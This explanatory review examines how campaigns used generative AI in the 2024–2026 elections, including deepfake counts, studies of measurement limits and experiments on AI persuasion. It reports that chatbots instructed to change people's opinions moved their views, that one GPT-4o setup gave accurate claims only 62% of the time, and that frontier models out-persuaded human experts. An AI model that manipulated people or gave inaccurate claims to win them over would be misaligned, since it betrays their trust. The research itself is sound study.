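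Interviewees most often described using AI for data analysis, such as uploading a spreadsheet to ChatGPT and asking what stood out. People on federal campaigns told the Texas team that they were reluctant to let AI communicate with voters and were watching state and local races to see how it went. Some consultants praised AI for microtargeting people on local issues and for writing to minority voters in several languages. Both uses tailor messages to a group, but the consultants' praise doesn't show how many voters received such messages.

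Jackson and Harper conducted their 20 interviews later, from October to December 2024, half before the election and half after. They spoke to consultants and AI vendors from both parties and to people from the technology industry, and heard that political use of generative AI was still at an early stage. Dean Jackson worked on both studies, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence. Neither sample was designed to estimate how common any practice was.

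Higher Ground Labs, a venture fund that invests in technology for Democratic campaigns, found in its *Takeaways from our 2024 Election Tech Survey* that most campaigns that responded used AI to write content, communicate with donors or plan events. Few used it for predictive modeling, data analysis or real-time engagement with voters. The Texas interviewees may have meant something simpler by data analysis, and many of them were consultants and vendors, who adopt tools earlier than campaigns do. Often a staff member was experimenting without any plan from the organization. The fund's *2024 Progressive AI Lab Report* concluded that 2024 was "the experimentation cycle". The fund had trained 3,626 people and paid for 14 AI projects, so it had good reason to report wider adoption if it could.

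By their own accounts, the presidential campaigns also made limited use of AI. In May 2024, Biden's campaign told the Associated Press that it used AI to build audiences, draft and analyze emails, and write content for volunteers to share (Subramanian, 2024, *Democrats race to design ways to best use AI in 2024 campaign*). It was also testing whether AI could sort the notes that volunteers took after talking to voters. Donald Trump's campaign said it used its own algorithms to deliver emails more efficiently and used no tools from AI companies.

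AI personalizes a message only when the text or speech it produces changes with the recipient. Campaigns can use AI to build audiences and sort notes, which helps them decide whom to contact about what, but a person may still write the message. They can also use it to draft a single email that goes to a million people. Apart from Daniels, Palmer and the chatbots, there are few documented cases of AI personalizing messages. Biden's campaign required a staff member to review AI-generated copy before using it, which would have ruled out a live chatbot.

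The strongest claims of success are in fundraising. Committees in both parties had spent millions of dollars by late August on AI-informed products for tasks such as drafting ads and nudging donors by text, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Tools Speed Up Campaign Work, Yet Skepticism Slows Adoption* (2024). Tech for Campaigns, a nonprofit that helps Democrats, ran an experiment across 14 Virginia campaigns in 2023 and found that AI-written emails raised three to four times as much per hour of work as emails written by staff. But if AI cuts the writing time to a quarter and donors give the same amount as before, the money raised per hour still quadruples. The time saved is valuable to a small campaign, but the result doesn't show that donors found the emails more persuasive, or that the emails differed from one donor to the next.

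### Why campaigns held back

Mike Nellis, whose company sells the fundraising assistant Quiller, rated AI's overall impact on the 2024 cycle "a two or a three out of 10" in Campaigns & Elections' *Why This Wasn’t an AI Election for Campaigns*. He said anyone arguing otherwise was lying or mistaken. This is one man's impression, but it matches the modest forecast he made in 2023.

Nellis attributed the limited use of AI first to fear. In Nellis's account, consultants did not understand the tools until they were too deep in the campaign to change how they worked. Campaigns are also poorly equipped to learn new software. Jackson and Martin's interviewees pointed out that a campaign is short-lived, with no permanent staff and nobody in charge of training. The Higher Ground survey found that technology typically gets only 1–10% of the budget, and many campaigns buy it late.

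*Campaigns & Elections* raises the possibility that billing also limited the use of AI. A firm that charges by the hour for copywriting loses income if AI does the work in a fraction of the time, unless it changes how it charges. This would apply more to consultants than to a candidate's own staff, who would welcome the time saved.

Democrats were particularly worried about their reputation because they had spent years attacking Trump over disinformation and feared charges of hypocrisy. One strategist close to Biden's campaign compared explaining the benefits of generative AI to explaining the benefits of an AK-47. Adam Schiff's Senate campaign used Quiller openly, but his campaign manager said he was still looking for an ethical way to use AI audio or video of a candidate. Betsy Hoover, a founding partner of Higher Ground Labs, had advised against using AI personalities in 2024 because voters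 already trusted politics too little. The fund later reported randomized trials in which using AI to make political ads caused no backlash. That suggests some of the fear was excessive, although viewers may mind an AI-assisted ad much less than a phone call from a machine.

### The consultants' survey

In a survey for the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), 86% of respondents had tried AI for campaign work and 59% used it at least weekly, which seems to contradict the evidence of limited use. But the interviews took place from April 22 to May 4, 2025, almost six months after the election, so some respondents may have started using AI after it. The pollsters interviewed 200 current or lapsed members, with a margin of error of 6.8 points, and Microsoft sponsored the survey. The 86% would also include a consultant who had only once asked ChatGPT for a list of slogans.

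The members mostly used AI for drafting, brainstorming and research. Campaigns & Elections' *Most Political Consultants Are Using AI, Study Finds* reports that the most common use, at 32%, was for proposals, presentations and other client material, and voters don't see pitches made to win clients. Asked about AI's role in the 2024 election, only 9% of members (about 18 people) called it "very significant", while 43% called it moderate and 43% minimal. Nellis's figure of two or three out of ten is compatible with 86% of his colleagues having tried the software.

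These reports all come from people describing their own work. In *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) say that little can be established independently because data is limited and disclosure in political ads is poor.

### By the 2026 midterms

For *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (November 2026), Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber ran detection software on websites, emails and X posts from 12,977 candidates. The software flagged 7.6% of the text samples and 6.1% of the images as AI-made. The amount of flagged content rose significantly between 2024 and 2025 in races for the US House and state legislatures. Candidates almost never disclosed their use of AI, and a check of 505 posts with flagged images found no labels.

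The study's data end in 2025, before the midterms. The study does not measure personalization, because the researchers collected mostly public material such as websites, which are the same for every visitor. They matched candidates to spending reports and found 129 who had paid for AI tools, most often for outreach or logistics. The software detected no AI content from 48% of these candidates, perhaps because their AI content went out in texts and calls that the researchers could not collect.

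For the 2026 cycle, Gueorguieva and colleagues cite the Wesleyan Media Project, which put spending on airing AI ads on television at nearly $80 million. That total isn't evidence of personalization, because many people can see the same ad. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* describes candidates using AI for personalized outreach in 2026, but neither the content study nor the ad total measures how much of it there was.

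### AI Steve and Takahiro Anno

Two candidates abroad built their 2024 campaigns around chatbots. In Britain's general election in July, the businessman Steve Endacott ran as AI Steve, an AI persona, and would have taken the seat himself if he had won. He came last in his Brighton constituency with 179 votes.

Takahiro Anno, a little-known independent candidate for governor of Tokyo, did much better that same month. His AI avatar answered 8,600 questions from voters, and he finished fifth out of 56 candidates. Schneier and Sanders call this perhaps the most effective use of conversational AI in that year's elections. Because voters contacted the avatar themselves, Anno did not need their phone numbers or permission to call them.

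But Anno won about 155,000 votes. Even if every question had come from a different person, and each had voted for him because of the answer, they would account for less than 6% of his total. The avatar could have won him more votes than that among people who watched it answer others, or through the publicity it brought him, but that influence would have come from broadcasting or news coverage rather than personal conversation.

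## Studies of whether AI changed the results

Researchers at the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, monitored the 2024 British general election for deepfakes. CETaS published three reports on AI and elections that year, none of which found evidence that AI had changed a result. But CETaS was looking for deceptive content that spread in public, and most personalized campaigning is not public and is not disinformation in the usual sense.

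### The CETaS reports

The first CETaS report, published in May 2024 before the British vote, found AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023. Some of the 112 were still to come that year, according to Think Digital Partners' *Time running out to counter AI threats before election* (2024), so the share among completed elections was higher. TechInformed reported that CETaS also compared results with polling and found no clear sign of a significant difference. Stockwell and Babuta (2024), the lead researcher and the center's director, wrote that there was "no clear evidence of a result being changed by AI".

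Polls are an imprecise way to measure whether AI changed the results. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points either way. Polls also reflect whatever has already influenced the people sampled. A deepfake released two days before the vote might create a gap between the last polls and the result, but a campaign that phoned voters steadily for two months would shift both.

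CETaS's second report, in September, covered the elections of June and July. It confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections*. A viral case was a piece or set of deceptive AI-made content that spread widely online. CETaS's public summaries give no minimum number of views, so "widely" was partly a matter of judgment. For scale, some fake audio clips of the Labour leader Keir Starmer drew 1.5 million views after they appeared in October 2023.

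CETaS researchers found cases by closely monitoring published material on AI in the campaign, which Stockwell's *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, submitted to Parliament in January 2025, calls "open-source literature". The British examples come mainly from the BBC and other news outlets. In practice, a journalist, fact-checker or another researcher usually had to notice a fake before CETaS could count it.

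Members of the public made most of the viral British fakes, and many said they were joking or trolling, CETaS wrote in The Strategist's *AI disinformation*. Foreign operations were often clumsy. One Russian-linked network, CopyCop, used chatbots to rewrite real news stories in ways meant to weaken support for Ukraine. It published many with its instructions to the chatbot still in the text, and few people engaged with the stories.

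The third report, in November, covered the American election. CETaS found "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate" volumes of viral AI disinformation, according to *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The most common type was a smear that showed a candidate saying or doing something they had not said or done. Others included fake celebrity endorsements and networks of automated accounts. Some Chinese-linked accounts ran polls on campaign issues to collect demographic information about American voters, which their operators could later use for targeting.

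CETaS also commissioned an analysis of how three prominent American deepfakes spread. The spread of one, a parody of Kamala Harris, peaked after Elon Musk reshared it. The ten most influential accounts that shared it all belonged to prominent right-leaning Americans, and there was no sign that any was a bot. Another deepfake showed a Secret Service agent smiling during an attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. The ten most influential accounts that shared it included three news providers and a fact-checking organization, and the news coverage that helped it spread clearly called it a fake. Its view count therefore includes many people who saw it in a story debunking it.

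### Why CETaS saw little effect, and the harm it did see

Stockwell gave Parliament two reasons for the lack of effect. First, AI accounted for little of the misleading content in circulation compared with false statements by influencers and politicians. Second, people who saw deepfakes often already agreed with them, so the fakes deepened partisan divisions instead of winning over undecided voters.

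The first reason is better supported. The best evidence for the second is the analysis of who shared the American fakes, but people who share political videos are more partisan than those who only watch them. In a survey that Gilbert + Tobin mention, 48% of American respondents felt that political deepfakes had influenced their choice. People are poor judges of what persuaded them, so this isn't a credible estimate of votes changed, but it doesn't support the idea that the only viewers were people who already agreed with the videos.

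CETaS did find other harms. Some users could not tell whether election material was real, and people who appeared in fakes faced spikes in online abuse. Several female British politicians appeared in deepfake pornography, which Stockwell warned could discourage women from standing for office. Suspicion of AI also caused harm. Internet users claimed that a real British candidate did not exist because his profile picture looked edited, and he received abuse as a result. In the United States, some people insisted that Joe Biden's televised address about leaving the race was fake, citing his skin color.

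*From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, November 2025) extended the work to the 2025 elections. The new concerns were financial scams, attempts to reduce turnout, fakes that were harder to debunk, and false material planted for chatbots to repeat. All of these involve deception, so the update still doesn't cover a party's ordinary outreach to its own voters.

### Other counts of AI-made content

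Other organizations also found that AI accounted for little of the false content in circulation, and Simon and Altay collect several of their figures. Meta, which had an interest in a low number, reported that less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms during the 2024 elections was AI-made. The News Literacy Project, an American nonprofit, put the share at about 6% of the examples it gathered during the US campaign. Images and quotes taken out of context were far more common. Because the organizations collected examples differently, the gap between 1% and 6% is weak evidence of which voters saw more AI.

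Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, found that about half of the uses they examined were not deceptive, and judged that people could have made the deceptive content cheaply without AI. An old photograph with a false caption can mislead people in much the same way as a generated one. This is a good argument about fake images, but it doesn't apply to personalized greetings and conversations, which people could not produce cheaply by the million.

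Results depend heavily on what researchers count. In India, researchers examined 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages and found AI-generated content in fewer than two dozen, about 1%. That count could not include the campaigns' cloned-voice calls, because phone calls are not forwarded as WhatsApp messages.

CETaS's count has the same gap. Stockwell's evidence to Parliament does mention cheap adverts tailored to different groups of voters, but as a future benefit of AI, and it lists deceptive robocalls as a future risk. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* raises a similar problem with the Breakout Scale, which researchers use to grade propaganda operations by how far they spread. The scale works poorly for operations that don't need a large audience, such as one the AI company Anthropic reported in April 2025, in which a firm ran fake social media personas for paying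 clients.

Mark Scott of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told a panel soon after the US election that campaigns were increasingly using language models to analyze voter data and target messages. He called the tools highly effective at reaching specific audiences, according to EDMO's *Generative AI and disinformation in 2024 elections*. But reaching an audience is only the second of the four steps from use to result, and counting deepfakes would not measure any of them.

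In *Lessons Learned*, Stockwell (2025) called for researchers to get better access to platform data. That would help them study targeted posts and advertisements, but not phone calls, whose records belong to campaigns, vendors and telephone companies.

### How large an effect anyone could detect

In the earlier example, calls that move 0.5% of 300,000 listeners gain a campaign 1,500 votes. If 5 million people vote, that is 0.03% of the total, about a hundredth of the margin of error in an ordinary poll. Nobody could detect an effect that small from the election result, even if it decided the race.

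A randomized trial can find much smaller effects than a comparison with polls can, but it needs a lot of people. If p is the share who would support the candidate anyway and d is the effect, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With p at 50% and d at one percentage point, n is about 39,000 people in each group. Halving the effect quadruples n, so detecting the half-point effect in the example takes about 157,000 people in each group.

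Even that assumes everyone in the first group hears the message, but a campaign can only randomize whom it calls, not who listens. If 30% of the people it calls listen, a half-point effect on listeners shrinks to 0.15 points across everyone called, and the trial needs about 1.7 million people per group. The campaign could reduce that to about 520,000 by also calling the comparison group, with an unrelated message, and comparing only the people who listened in each group. A university would struggle to pay for that many calls, but a company making 25 million calls in two weeks could have included the trial in its ordinary calling.

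CETaS reports no evidence of an effect, but its methods could have detected a sudden swing after a famous fake, not a shift of 1,500 votes caused by phone calls.

### Are large effects ruled out?

Simon and Altay go further than CETaS, arguing that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, it would have left traces, such as results far from the polls or odd patterns in voter engagement, even in poor data. They conclude that the evidence "rules out strong, measurable effects" but not subtler ones.

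They are probably right if "strong" means a sudden national swing of several points. The argument quickly weakens below that size, for the reasons just given, and the word "measurable" makes the claim partly true by definition. The word "subtle" can also mislead, because an effect too small to see in a national total can still decide a close local race. Stockwell told Parliament that local elections may carry more risk, since voters may be more open-minded about the candidates and fewer people are watching for fakes.

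Simon and Altay also argue that AI can't have persuaded many people if campaigns rarely used it for persuasion. This argument applies well to the United States, where few campaigns let AI talk to voters, but less well to India.

The best reason to doubt that AI had large effects comes from research that predates ChatGPT. Kalla and Broockman, two American political scientists, pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and added nine of their own. Their best estimate of the effect on whom Americans vote for in general elections was zero. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, and the ads had only small effects on turnout. If human canvassers and hundreds of ads move so few people, a 30-second call in a cloned voice would have to be unusually persuasive to move many. These findings are a stronger reason for doubt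 than the failure to detect effects in 2024, though they would count for less if AI messages turned out to be much more persuasive than earlier ones.

### Does tailoring make a message more persuasive?

Early experiments suggested that tailoring messages added little. In 2024 Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write political messages using up to nine facts about each recipient. According to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), the messages were persuasive, but on average no more so than a well-written generic one. Earlier research on microtargeting had suggested the same. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) notes that tailored messages rarely beat the single most persuasive message for the whole population.

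Studies that matched messages to personality often had more promising results. Matz and colleagues found that ChatGPT's messages were generally more persuasive when they fitted the reader's psychological profile. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) calls it premature to conclude that personality is more useful than age or income, because the studies differ in many other ways. One difference is what they measure. Simon and Altay point out that studies asking people to rate a message's persuasiveness find much larger effects than those measuring whether people's opinions changed.

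All of those studies used messages that people read once. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested conversations, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to change their mind, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive conversations moved people's ratings by an average of 9.4 points, which does not mean they would change 9.4% of votes.

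The researchers personalized the conversations in three ways. They gave the model the participant's starting opinion and reasons, trained models on conversations paired with demographic and political details, or used a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade the participant. On average, personalization added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point.

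Talking with a model moved people 2.9 to 3.6 points further than reading a 200-word message by the same model, which is seven to eight times what personalization added. Conversation also allows some personalization, because a model that hears Carol's objections can respond to them without any file on her. The 0.43 figure measures the value of knowing about her beforehand. On this evidence, a campaign with a chatbot gets little from buying more data about the people it talks to.

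Telling the model to support its arguments with facts and evidence made it more persuasive than any other instruction did, but also less accurate. With that instruction, the most persuasive version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured actions as well as opinions. It tested whether 14,779 British adults would sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, by going to a separate website and entering their name and email address. A conversation with an AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Packing the conversation with facts, among the best ways to change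 opinions, was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The researchers found no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing, although with only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, they could have missed a moderate one.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that comparisons of personalized and generic messages may give different results when they measure behavior, so the 0.43 points may not apply to turnout. They also found that the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. CETaS expected little effect when the audience already agreed, but a campaign can gain votes by turning out supporters who would otherwise stay home.

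*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that by mid-2026 frontier models were more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations, even when the experts had prepared and had incentives to win. It cautions that the effect on candidate choice may differ, and that in mass persuasion a message's reach can matter more than its persuasiveness.

In nearly all these experiments, researchers paid people to take part. When Chen and colleagues advertised their chatbot, only about 0.9% of the people who saw the $1 offer had a real conversation. If each of those people had moved by the 9.4 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured in 2025, the average shift among everyone who saw the ad would have been about 0.08 points on a 100-point scale. In the 2025 experiments, around 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later, which would reduce the average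 shift to about 0.03 points.
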